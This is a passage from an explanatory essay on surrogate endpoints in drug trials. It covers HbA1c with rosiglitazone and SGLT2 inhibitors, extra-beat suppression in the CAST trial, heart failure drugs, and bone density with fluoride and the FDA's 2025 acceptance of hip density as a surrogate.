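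The FDA approved interferon gamma based on the trial, but the drug's value is now less certain. Leiding, Pettiford and colleagues (2026), in *How I Treat*, note that most patients now take preventive antifungal drugs, which were not widely used in 1991. Small studies since then have found no difference in infections between patients who add interferon gamma and those who take only preventive antibiotics and antifungals. Leiding and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

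### Blood sugar and rosiglitazone

Judging diabetes drugs by their effect on blood sugar has led to both overestimates and underestimates of their benefit. The usual measurement is HbA1c, the percentage of hemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months. Regulators have long approved diabetes drugs for lowering HbA1c. Lower blood sugar protects the small vessels of the eyes and kidneys, but HbA1c is a much poorer guide to a drug's effect on the heart, and heart disease is the leading cause of death in type 2 diabetes.

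Rosiglitazone, the earlier example of failure D, reached the market in the United States in 1999 and in Europe in 2000, after short trials showed that it lowered HbA1c. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack on the drug (interval 3% to 98%). *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) describes the larger RECORD trial, which followed 4,447 patients for more than five years. Adding rosiglitazone to other diabetes drugs did not reduce cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions overall.

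Heart failure was about twice as common on rosiglitazone in RECORD. The evidence on heart attacks was less clear, with a hazard ratio of 1.14 and a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. Rosiglitazone makes the kidneys retain salt and water, which puts more strain on the heart and plausibly explains the excess heart failure. An HbA1c test can't detect retained fluid. In 2010 European regulators took the drug off the market and the FDA restricted its use, though the FDA lifted most of the restrictions three years later.

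In December 2008, in response to the rosiglitazone findings, the FDA began to require evidence on cardiovascular risk for new diabetes drugs. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the company had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The trials were meant to rule out harm, so a company could run one without expecting a benefit.

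### EMPA-REG OUTCOME

Empagliflozin was one of the drugs that companies tested under this rule. It blocks SGLT2, a kidney protein that returns sugar from the forming urine to the blood. Patients then lose sugar in their urine, and their blood sugar falls.

The EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial, published in 2015, gave empagliflozin or placebo to 7,020 people with type 2 diabetes and established cardiovascular disease, for a median of 3.1 years. Doctors could adjust the patients' other diabetes drugs, which narrowed the difference in HbA1c between the groups from a little over half a percentage point after 12 weeks to about 0.3 points near the end.

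| Outcome | Empagliflozin | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 10.5% | 12.1% | 0.86 (0.74–0.99) |
| Cardiovascular death | 3.7% | 5.9% | 0.62 (0.49–0.77) |
| Hospital admission for heart failure | 2.7% | 4.1% | 0.65 (0.50–0.85) |
| Death from any cause | 5.7% | 8.3% | 0.68 (0.57–0.82) |
| Heart attack | 4.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 (0.70–1.09) |
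| Stroke | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.18 (0.89–1.56) |

The fall in blood sugar is far too small to explain a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. In 2009, Kausik Ray and his colleagues pooled five trials that compared more and less intensive control of blood sugar. Patients under more intensive control had an HbA1c about 0.9 percentage points lower and 15% fewer coronary events, but no fewer deaths. In one of those trials, ACCORD, intensive treatment lowered HbA1c by about a point more than standard treatment, but deaths were 22% higher. On this evidence, a reduction of half a point should have prevented perhaps 8% of coronary events and few or no deaths.

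The benefits in EMPA-REG OUTCOME also do not fit an effect of lower blood sugar, which would be expected to protect mainly against heart attacks, and only after years. The effect on heart attacks was small and uncertain, while heart failure and deaths began to fall within months.

Saxagliptin, a diabetes drug from another class, lowered HbA1c by about 0.3 points in a trial of 16,492 patients under the same FDA rule. It left the combined rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke unchanged, and raised hospital admissions for heart failure by 27%. A doctor looking only at HbA1c would have had little reason to prefer empagliflozin over saxagliptin.

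### Benefit without diabetes

DAPA-HF, published in 2019, separated the benefit from blood sugar more directly. It tested dapagliflozin, another SGLT2 inhibitor, in 4,744 people with heart failure and a reduced ejection fraction, more than half of whom did not have diabetes. Over a median of 18 months, 16.3% of patients on dapagliflozin died of cardiovascular causes or had an episode of worsening heart failure, compared with 21.2% on placebo (hazard ratio 0.74, confidence interval 0.65 to 0.85). The hazard ratio was almost the same, at 0.73, in people without diabetes, whose HbA1c was normal or nearly so and hardly changed.

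It is still uncertain how the drugs protect the heart. SGLT2 carries sodium along with sugar, so blocking it makes the kidneys excrete more salt and water. This is roughly the reverse of what rosiglitazone does, and it would reduce the strain on the heart. The drugs also lower blood pressure slightly and reduce the pressure inside the kidney's filters, which slows kidney damage. The heart may also benefit from burning more ketones, a fuel the body makes from fat, or the drugs may act on sodium transport in heart muscle cells.

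Silvio Inzucchi and colleagues found in the EMPA-REG OUTCOME data that a rise in hematocrit statistically accounted for about half of the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. This is no reason to think that a higher hematocrit itself saves lives, since raising it with epoetin increased deaths. Hematocrit rises when the blood contains less water, so the rise may simply indicate which patients lost the most fluid. It may also reflect a change in the kidneys that leads the body to make more red cells.

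These drugs do not perfectly match the diagram for failure C, in which the treatment blocks another pathway by which the disease causes harm. If SGLT2 inhibitors protect hearts in people who have never had diabetes, much of their benefit may be unrelated to diabetes, which would make it a helpful version of the off-target effect in failure D. The equation does not depend on this distinction, because both are a direct effect, g, that reduces deaths. Fleming (2005) similarly warns in *Surrogate Endpoints And FDA's Accelerated Approval Process* that a surrogate on one of several pathways can either overestimate or underestimate a treatment's benefit.

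SGLT2 inhibitors lowered HbA1c enough for the FDA to approve them as diabetes drugs in 2013 and 2014, before anyone knew about their larger benefit to the heart. If they had helped the heart as much without lowering blood sugar, a diabetes company would have dropped them.

### Why false negatives stay hidden

Companies seldom pay for an outcomes trial of a drug that did not improve its surrogate, so researchers rarely learn whether such a drug would have helped patients. Suppose companies develop 200 drugs, half of which help patients, and the surrogate improves with 70 of the helpful drugs and 30 of the useless ones. Those 100 drugs go on to outcomes trials, where the 30 useless ones fail, and researchers publish papers about how the surrogate misled them. The companies drop the other 100 drugs, including 30 that work. The surrogate produced 30 false positives and 30 false negatives, but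 the medical literature contains only the false positives.

Published failures therefore can't show how often failure C occurs. Ciani and colleagues cite an analysis in which trials whose main endpoint was a surrogate reported treatment effects more than 40% larger than trials that measured outcomes important to patients. This is good evidence that surrogates often make published treatments look more effective than they are, but it doesn't include the benefits of drugs that companies abandoned. The same evidence is missing wherever an early test decides which candidates get a full trial, including in research where AI systems discard ideas that score badly.

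Most drugs that fail to change a well-chosen surrogate probably don't work, so these examples don't imply that many good drugs have been abandoned. Evidence from Alzheimer's disease partly supports this. Companies ran outcomes trials of several antibodies that removed little or no amyloid plaque, and the trials found no large benefit that amyloid scans had missed. Few other fields have run outcomes trials of drugs with so little effect on the surrogate.

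The known cases were discovered because someone measured the outcome for another reason. The interferon gamma investigators changed their endpoint before they had any results. The makers of SGLT2 inhibitors ran large cardiovascular trials because the FDA was worried about another case like rosiglitazone. By 2020 most of the trials under the 2008 rule had found no added risk of heart attack or stroke, and the FDA proposed replacing the fixed risk limits with broader requirements for safety data. Under that proposal, a company with a new diabetes drug would have less reason to run the kind of trial that revealed empagliflozin's benefit to the heart.

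## Heart rhythm drugs after a heart attack: a better surrogate and more deaths

Encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats very effectively. In the 1980s many doctors gave them to people who had survived a heart attack, because survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. A randomised trial then found that patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on placebo. This is the best-known example of failure D, an off-target effect that outweighs any benefit. The example is unusually clear because the trial admitted only patients whose surrogate, the frequency of extra beats, had already improved on one of the drugs.

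### Extra beats and sudden death

A normal heartbeat starts in the upper part of the heart and spreads to the ventricles, the two large chambers that pump blood out. An extra ventricular beat starts in the ventricles, before the next normal beat is due. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* (Lavalle, Trivigno et al., 2021) reports that about 40% of adults have these beats during a day of monitoring. They are usually harmless in a healthy heart.

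Fleming and DeMets cite a nearly fourfold higher risk of cardiac death in patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, note that these arrhythmias predict cardiac death independently of how weakly the heart pumps, which made them less likely to be only a sign of a badly damaged heart. A causal link was also plausible, because many sudden deaths come from ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping, and a badly timed extra beat can start it. It therefore seemed that removing the extra beats would prevent deaths.

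The FDA approved encainide, flecainide and moricizine for arrhythmias that were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. Doctors also prescribed such drugs to patients with mild symptoms or none, and Fleming and DeMets estimate that more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States. The trials that might have tested this practice were too small. In one, a similar drug called aprindine reduced extra beats for a year. Only 28 of the 142 patients died, 12 on the drug and 16 on placebo, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

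### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Institutes of Health funded a trial large enough to answer the question, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in June 1987. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Most had a weakened heart.

Before randomisation, each patient tried one or more of the three drugs. Patients continued only if a drug suppressed at least 80% of their extra beats, or 90% of their short runs of rapid beats. Of the 2,309 patients who entered this phase, 1,727 (75%) passed it, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators then randomly assigned them to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo, so a failure to suppress the beats could not explain a bad result.

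In April 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial because too many patients on the drugs were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
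| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 2.4 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (8.3% versus 3.5%), somewhat less than the tripling that reviews often quote.

A doctor treating these patients would probably not have noticed the extra deaths. The drugs caused one additional death for every 21 patients over ten months, and a sudden death after a heart attack looks like a result of the disease the drug was meant to treat. Fainting, non-fatal arrhythmias and heart failure were no more common on the drugs than on placebo. The doctor would have seen far fewer extra beats on the recordings, and most patients doing well.

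The investigators continued with moricizine, which had not caused a similar excess of deaths. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they changed the entry rules to recruit patients at higher risk and allowed a larger dose. They also used a control group from the first day of treatment. In CAST, any patient killed by a drug during the trial run would have been left out of the comparison, because randomisation came afterwards.

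In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 in the new control group, who received placebo or no treatment. The investigators stopped this trial early too. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo in the long-term phase, a difference well within the range of chance. Suppressing extra beats therefore brought no visible benefit even in patients who tolerated the drug.

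### How suppressing extra beats can cause a lethal rhythm

A heart muscle cell fires when sodium ions rush in through channels in its membrane. The current sets off the neighbouring cells, so a wave of activity travels through the muscle. Each cell then needs a moment to recover before it can fire again. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine block some of the sodium channels. A stray impulse is then less likely to set off the muscle around it, so there are fewer extra beats. But the drugs also slow every wave, including that of a normal heartbeat.

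In healthy muscle the slower wave usually does no harm. In a damaged heart it can start to circle, a process called re-entry:

1. A wave reaches scarred or oxygen-starved muscle, where some fibres recover later than others.
2. The fibres that have not recovered block the wave, which travels around them through neighbouring muscle.
3. Because the drug has slowed the wave, the blocked fibres have recovered by the time it reaches their far end.
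4. The wave passes back through them, reaches muscle that is ready to fire again and repeats the circuit. The ventricles may then beat too fast to pump, or begin to fibrillate.

A wave can keep circling only if the circuit is longer than the wavelength, which is the wave's speed multiplied by the muscle's recovery time (Lane and Tinker, 2017, *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*). If muscle takes a quarter of a second to recover and the wave travels at 60 cm per second, the wavelength is 15 cm. A wave on a 10 cm circuit then runs into muscle that has not recovered, and dies out. If a drug halves the speed, the wavelength falls to 7.5 cm and the same circuit can sustain the wave.

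Real drugs change the recovery time as well as the speed. *Electrophysiological and anatomical factors determine arrhythmic risk in acute myocardial ischaemia* (Martinez-Navarro, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of human ventricles with a blocked coronary artery. Halving the sodium current slowed the wave in oxygen-starved muscle from 43 to 31 cm per second. It also widened the gap in recovery time between starved and healthy muscle from 50 to 330 milliseconds, which makes the one-way block in step 2 more likely. With a 25% reduction, chosen to represent a drug, the gap was 140 milliseconds. With the current halved, extra beats started re-entry more easily from the right ventricle but less often from the left.

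The drugs therefore seem to reduce the number of extra beats while making some of the remaining ones more dangerous. If extra beats started all the fatal arrhythmias in CAST, and the drugs kept suppressing 80% of extra beats, each remaining one must have been, on average, about 13 times as likely to kill as an extra beat without the drugs. The true figure could be quite different because a normal beat may also start re-entry in a heart where the electrical wave travels slowly.

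### How much of this is established

The randomised comparison in CAST establishes that encainide and flecainide caused the excess deaths. The drugs' blocking of sodium channels and slowing of conduction, which doctors can see on an electrocardiogram, are also well established. Experiments support the next step, that the drugs can worsen arrhythmias. According to Packer, Munger and colleagues (1997), in *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, flecainide had made arrhythmias easier to provoke in every study of animals with earlier heart attacks. Moreno, Zhu and colleagues (2011), in *A computational model to predict the effects of class I anti-arrhythmic drugs*, predicted that flecainide would worsen arrhythmias at concentrations that patients reach, and results in rabbit hearts matched the prediction.

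This evidence gives good reason to infer that re-entry killed the patients in CAST, but it doesn't prove it. It is less clear whether the main danger came from old scar or from muscle that was short of oxygen at the time.

Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, reanalysed the CAST data to see whether oxygen shortage played a role. They counted each patient's first event, whether a cardiac death or arrest, a non-fatal heart attack, or new or worse angina (chest pain from a lack of oxygen). The totals were almost equal, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, against 17 on placebo. They suggest that the two groups had similar numbers of episodes of oxygen shortage, and that the drugs made survivable episodes fatal.

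The evidence for this theory is weaker than the matching totals make it seem. The same numbers imply 76 non-fatal events on the drugs and 112 on placebo, but the main analysis of CAST found no difference in non-fatal heart attacks or angina. The researchers also proposed the theory after they knew about the deaths.

A non-Q-wave heart attack, named after its pattern on the electrocardiogram, often leaves living muscle that is still short of blood. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* cites a CAST analysis in which the drugs multiplied the risk by 8.7 after heart attacks of this type and by 1.7 after Q-wave heart attacks. This is further evidence that the harm depended more on oxygen shortage than on scar, though the subgroups had so few deaths that these estimates are imprecise.

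Re-entry also can't explain all the deaths. Eleven patients on the drugs and three on placebo died of shock after a new heart attack, when the heart became too weak to maintain blood pressure. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* that flecainide weakens the contraction of heart muscle. Some patients may therefore have died of heart attacks they would otherwise have survived. This would be a second way the drugs did harm, and counting extra beats wouldn't detect it either.

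### Why failure A is not enough

Encainide and flecainide must have killed people through some effect other than suppressing extra beats. The drug and placebo groups were nearly equal in size, but 37 more people died on the drugs. Extra beats may only mark a damaged heart and never cause death, in which case suppressing them would be useless, as in failure A. But a useless drug should have produced about as many deaths as placebo.

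We can use the earlier equation to bound that harm, the direct effect g. The drugs caused a net 48 additional deaths per 1,000 patients. If failure A is true, the surrogate's own influence, b, is zero and g is 48. At the other extreme, suppose the extra beats caused the entire fourfold risk and the drugs removed them all. The drugs would then have prevented three-quarters of the 28 cardiac deaths per 1,000 on placebo, or 21 deaths, so g would have to be 69 to produce the net 48. We can't determine from CAST which value of b is right, but g is harmful throughout this range.

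The drugs themselves probably caused the deaths by provoking arrhythmias, an effect for which there is laboratory evidence. The equation allows one alternative, that extra beats protect against death and the patients died because the drugs removed them. This explanation has little support, because patients with more extra beats die more often and nobody has found a way the beats would protect the heart.

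Failure A may still be part of the explanation. The long-term moricizine result is consistent with a drug that had no benefit and no further harm, but also with one whose small harm cancelled a small benefit. As with torcetrapib, the surrogate can be ineffective and the drug toxic at the same time.

Failure D does not fit perfectly either. Its diagram shows a harm independent of the disease, but the harm in CAST seems to have depended on the patients' damaged hearts. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers, in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. Karakasis and colleagues describe an observational study in which patients with obstructed coronary arteries did worse on drugs of flecainide's class than on sotalol, another rhythm drug (hazard ratio 3.80, interval 1.67 to 8.67). Selected patients without obstructions had no excess deaths.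 Doctors chose who received which drug, so the comparison is not a fair test, but it is consistent with g depending on the state of the heart.

Encainide and flecainide probably caused arrhythmias by blocking the same sodium channels through which they suppressed extra beats, so the harm was not "off-target" in the usual sense. A more selective sodium channel blocker might have been just as dangerous. Torcetrapib, by contrast, raised blood pressure through an action unrelated to CETP, which chemists could remove in later drugs. Blocking a different channel did not solve the problem. Lane and Tinker describe a trial of d-sotalol, which blocks potassium channels, in patients similar to those in CAST. That trial also stopped early, with deaths at 5.0% on the drug and 3.1% on placebo.

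### Beta-blockers

Beta-blockers reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart. They suppress extra beats less than flecainide does, but they save lives. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which enrolled 3,837 people soon after a heart attack and reported in 1982, 7.2% of patients on propranolol died, compared with 9.8% on placebo. Lavalle and colleagues note that current guidelines describe beta-blockers as the only drugs for ventricular arrhythmias that randomised trials have shown to prolong survival.

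A beta-blocker slows the heart, so the muscle needs less oxygen, and it blunts the surges of adrenaline that help start fibrillation. Both effects can prevent deaths even if the number of extra beats hardly falls, so much of the benefit is closer to failure C. Ranking the drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats would have put flecainide ahead of propranolol, although propranolol was better for survival. Only 27% of the patients in CAST were taking a beta-blocker, according to Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I*.

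### Milrinone and flosequinan

Fleming and DeMets found the same pattern in heart failure, in which the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs. Drugs that increase the heart's output or the time a patient can exercise seemed likely to prolong life. Milrinone makes the heart contract more strongly and widens blood vessels. In the PROMISE trial, published in 1991, 1,088 people with severe heart failure took milrinone tablets or placebo. Over a median of about six months, 168 of 561 patients (30%) died on milrinone and 127 of 527 (24%) on placebo. The death rate was 28% higher on the drug, with a confidence interval from 1% to 61%, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

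Flosequinan, which also widens blood vessels, improved exercise tolerance enough for the FDA to approve it in 1992. The PROFILE trial then compared it with placebo in 2,354 patients and was stopped after an average follow-up of ten months. The hazard ratio for death with flosequinan was 1.39 (1.15 to 1.67). The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 1993.

Here too, failure A could explain a lack of benefit but not the extra deaths, so milrinone and flosequinan must have done harm in some other way. Milrinone raises calcium levels inside heart muscle cells, which can provoke arrhythmias, and makes the heart use more energy. The trial did not establish which effect killed patients.

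Exercise tolerance also matters in itself, because patients care about being able to walk without losing their breath. In PROFILE, patients on flosequinan were more likely than those on placebo to feel better during the first month. Some people with severe heart failure might accept a shorter life in return for that improvement, but they could make that choice only after a trial had measured the drug's effect on survival.

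Beta-blockers again had the opposite effect. They can weaken the heart's pumping at first, so for years doctors avoided them in heart failure. In the MERIT-HF trial, published in 1999, 3,991 patients with heart failure received the beta-blocker metoprolol or placebo in groups of almost equal size. Of these patients, 145 died on metoprolol and 217 on placebo.

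## Bone density: a surrogate that holds for some drugs and not for others

None of the rhythm drugs in CAST saved lives by suppressing extra heartbeats, but bone density is a valid surrogate for some drugs and not for others. Sodium fluoride raised bone density sharply, yet women who took it broke more bones. In trials of other osteoporosis drugs, larger gains in density have been associated with fewer fractures, and in December 2025 the FDA accepted density as a validated surrogate.

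People with osteoporosis have lost so much bone that what remains breaks easily. Doctors measure bone density with a DXA scan, which uses low-dose X-rays to estimate the mineral content of the hip or spine. Density predicts fractures well. *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update 1* (2016), which the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH) submitted to the FDA, cites a study of 9,704 American women. In that study, hip fractures were about ten times as common in the quarter with the lowest hip density as in the quarter with the highest. Density also accounts for 60 to 70% of bone strength in laboratory tests. It is therefore very likely on the causal pathway to fractures, which makes failure A a poor explanation for what happened with fluoride.

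### The fluoride trial

The standard treatments of the 1980s, estrogen and calcitonin, mainly slowed bone loss, whereas fluoride built new bone. B. Lawrence Riggs and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested fluoride in 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and previous spinal fractures. The women took either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo for four years, and all of them took calcium.

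Compared with placebo, fluoride raised median bone density by 35% in the lower spine and by 10 to 12% at two sites in the hip, but lowered it by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone. Women on fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures, compared with 136 among women on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 among women on placebo.

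Most of these nonvertebral fractures were incomplete, according to *Fluoride and Bone* (Lindsay, 1990), an editorial published with the trial. Fluoride often caused leg pain, and doctors may have found more incomplete fractures because they examined painful legs more closely. Closer examination would not explain why complete fractures were also about twice as common on fluoride.

The trial had weaknesses. Only 135 of the 202 women completed it, and one letter in *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis* argued that the design may have magnified the risks and minimised the benefits. The dose may also have been too high. *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* gives it as 34 mg of fluoride, and some small, varied trials suggest that less than 20 mg a day might reduce fractures.

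But a trial of the same dose in 84 women in Detroit also found no reduction in vertebral fractures. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the FDA's outside advisers reviewed both trials and agreed unanimously that they did not provide adequate evidence that fluoride was safe and effective. A later Cochrane review, *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues, 2000), concluded that fluoride raises bone density in the spine without reducing vertebral fractures, and that higher doses increase the risk of other fractures.

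### How bone can become denser and weaker

Bone mineral is mostly tiny crystals of hydroxyapatite, a compound of calcium and phosphate. Fluoride replaces part of this compound and changes the size and structure of the crystals. This makes bone denser but more brittle, according to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Lindsay adds that the new bone may be disorganised, more like immature bone than the layered bone of a healthy adult. A DXA scan measures the amount of mineral, but not the quality of the crystals or the organisation of the tissue.

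If strength rose in proportion to density, a spine with 35% more mineral of normal quality would be 35% stronger. For the denser spine to be no stronger than before, its material would have to be about 26% weaker at any given density. This is only an illustration, because real bone does not follow this simple rule and the trial did not measure strength directly.

Fluoride raised density in the spine, which is mostly spongy bone, but lowered it in the shaft of the radius, which is mostly compact bone. Some of the extra limb fractures may therefore have come from a loss of compact bone, which a forearm scan could have detected. A hip scan would still have been misleading, because hip density rose by at least 10%, yet Lindsay describes a worrying, though not statistically significant, increase in hip fractures.

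Fluoride is closest to failure D. In the earlier equation, b is the benefit of more bone of normal quality, and the direct effect g is the harm from weaker material. The new bone that raised the density reading was itself abnormal, so the benefit and the harm were much harder to separate than with torcetrapib. One could also say that b is close to zero for bone formed on fluoride. Either way, the value of b from other osteoporosis drugs would give the wrong prediction for fluoride.

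### The SABRE analyses

The fluoride result damaged confidence in bone density, and since the mid-1990s companies have had to run large fracture trials to win approval for osteoporosis drugs. IFP reports that these trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants and often cost more than $500 million. In 2013 researchers founded SABRE, the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint, to find out whether density could replace fractures as the trial endpoint. They obtained patient-level data from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, according to the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR) statement *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025).

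Twenty-two of these trials, with 122,235 participants in total, compared a drug with placebo and had the data needed to relate hip density to fractures. In *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024) examined how the drugs' effects on density related to their effects on fractures across these trials. The table gives their results for density after 24 months, which come from 14 or 15 of the trials, depending on the type of fracture.

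| Type of fracture | r² (95% interval) | Threshold gain in total hip density |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebral, seen on X-rays | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) | 1.43% |
| All clinical fractures | 0.71 (0.32–0.83) | 2.04% |
| Nonvertebral | 0.53 (0.11–0.72) | 2.13% |
| Hip | 0.41 (0.02–0.65) | 3.07% |

The r² is the share of the variation in fracture reduction across trials that differences in density account for. The threshold, called the surrogate threshold effect, is the smallest gain in density over placebo that predicts a statistically significant reduction in fractures. A drug that raised hip density by 2.5% more than placebo would pass the threshold for every fracture type in the table except hip fracture.

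Researchers often treat an r² above 0.65 as a sign of a strong surrogate, though this threshold is only a convention. Hip density meets it for vertebral fractures and for all clinical fractures. The association is weakest and least certain for hip fractures, partly because there were only 837 of them. Hip fractures are also among the most dangerous, and about a quarter of patients die within a year.

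In an analysis of individual patients in FNIH's submission, changes in hip density accounted for 62 to 67% of the drugs' effect on vertebral, hip and nonvertebral fractures. The estimate for hip fractures was very uncertain, with an interval from 31% to 98%. If these figures are roughly right, about a third of the benefit comes from effects other than the change in hip density, so these drugs also have a direct effect g, but one that prevents fractures.

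None of the 22 trials tested fluoride. Judged on density alone, fluoride would probably have passed, since it increased hip density by more than three times the highest threshold. Riggs and colleagues measured density at slightly different sites and over four years, but even half the gain would have exceeded that threshold.

### Why the same scan works for other drugs

Cells called osteoclasts constantly dissolve old bone, and osteoblasts build new bone in its place. After menopause, osteoclasts remove more than osteoblasts replace. Seventeen of the 22 trials tested antiresorptive drugs, which slow this removal, including bisphosphonates, estrogen and denosumab. Three others tested drugs related to parathyroid hormone, such as teriparatide, which stimulate bone formation. Romosozumab both slows removal and stimulates formation. Odanacatib stops osteoclasts from dissolving bone but leaves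 the cells alive, which may help preserve bone formation.

All these drugs change the balance between bone removal and formation while keeping the bone's material and structure close to normal or improving them. The bone they preserve or add therefore strengthens the skeleton, as density readings suggest. Fluoride changed the mineral itself, so higher density no longer meant stronger bone.

To judge whether density can be trusted for a drug, researchers need to know what kind of bone the drug produces as well as whether it produces any. A rule that density is reliable for drugs that act on bone cells but not for those that act on bone chemistry would be too simple, because fluoride appeared to do both. IFP describes fluoride as acting directly on the mineral rather than through the renewal of bone. But fluoride also appeared to make bone cells multiply, and in 1990 Lindsay called it the only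 agent that could induce new bone formation. It could reasonably have been classed as a bone-building drug, like teriparatide.

Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, tested whether the association depends on how a drug works. For vertebral fractures, the r² at 24 months was 0.73 for all drugs and 0.78 for antiresorptives alone. This similarity is weak evidence that the drug's mechanism doesn't matter, because only two of the 14 trials tested other kinds of drug, and removing them could change the r² only modestly unless they were very unusual.

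The results for individual drugs are more informative. Odanacatib reduced vertebral fractures by about as much as its effect on density predicted. Romosozumab raised hip density by about 6% in a year, far more than the other drugs did, and its effect on fractures was also within the predicted range. In trials of the three drugs related to parathyroid hormone, vertebral fractures fell by more than predicted, though these trials were small. If the predictions from density were wrong for these three drugs, they underestimated the benefit, as in failure C.

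Similar gains in bone density did not always reduce fracture risk by similar amounts. In one trial, women who took abaloparatide and then alendronate gained 4.3% more hip density than women who took placebo and then alendronate, and had 85% lower odds of a vertebral fracture. In another, women who took romosozumab and then alendronate gained 3.8% more hip density than women who took only alendronate, and had 50% lower odds. The 2025 analysis attributes the smaller reduction to the comparison with an active drug, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the difference in density was measured against the same drug. The first trial was also fairly small, so chance may explain part of the difference between the trials.

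### What the FDA accepted

On 19 December, the FDA (2025) announced that companies can use the percentage change in total hip bone density over 24 months instead of fractures in phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally precede approval. The decision covers trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The announcement does not restrict the surrogate to any class of drug or specify a minimum gain.

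This is broader than parts of the original proposal. In FNIH's submission, the SABRE team argued that density should count as validated for new antiresorptive drugs, and listed its use for other kinds of drug as a gap in knowledge. As safeguards, the team also proposed requiring companies to show normal or improved bone quality in animals and fewer vertebral fractures in a randomised trial in people. Neither safeguard appears in the FDA's announcement.

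The FDA has asked for separate animal studies of bone quality. Its guidance for drug companies, *Osteoporosis* (2019), recommends testing new drugs in two species. For postmenopausal osteoporosis, one is usually the rat and the other a larger animal, such as a sheep or monkey, whose compact bone renews itself more extensively. Researchers remove the animals' ovaries to imitate menopause and give some of them the drug for several months or longer. They measure bone density and test bone strength, for example by compressing vertebrae and bending long bones. If treated animals' bones are weaker than untreated animals' bones of the same density, the drug has probably damaged bone quality.

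Human trials can show that bone density has predicted fractures for existing drugs, but they can't show whether a new drug will produce bone of normal quality. The animal studies test bone quality directly, before thousands of people take the drug.

### A drug with a new mechanism

The case for relying on density is strongest when a new drug works like one already in the SABRE data. In July 2025, before the general decision, the FDA allowed Entera Bio to use density as the endpoint in its phase 3 trial of EB613, a pill form of teriparatide. The trial data on teriparatide and related drugs give good reason to expect that more density will mean fewer fractures. They would be much weaker evidence that density predicts fractures for a drug that altered the crystals or the protein fibres around them.

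IFP replies that fluoride was exceptional and is largely irrelevant to how most osteoporosis drugs work, and that a similar compound would not reach clinical trials today because companies must first show in animals that bone density still tracks strength. Good arguments support this view. Riggs and colleagues already suspected that bone formed on fluoride might be weaker, so the danger was not a complete surprise. Density has also predicted benefit across several kinds of drug, much as lower LDL has prevented heart attacks whichever drug produced it. Requiring a fracture trial for every new mechanism would make some useful drugs too expensive to develop.

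But the number of mechanisms matters more here than the number of patients. The 22 trials cover about seven types of drug (bisphosphonates, estrogens, drugs that act on estrogen receptors, denosumab, parathyroid hormone drugs, romosozumab and odanacatib). Suppose density was valid for all seven, and that they were a random sample of the mechanisms future drugs might use. Density could still fail for up to 35% of those mechanisms, at the 95% confidence level. Adding thousands more patients on bisphosphonates would not reduce that limit.

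The real risk is probably much lower, because companies do not choose mechanisms at random and animal tests should exclude many drugs that weaken bone. Some extrapolation is therefore reasonable, but for an unfamiliar mechanism, most of the reassurance comes from the animal tests rather than the high r² in human trials. The SABRE team proposes also requiring that a drug reduce vertebral fractures, which would provide a direct check in people that fluoride would have failed.

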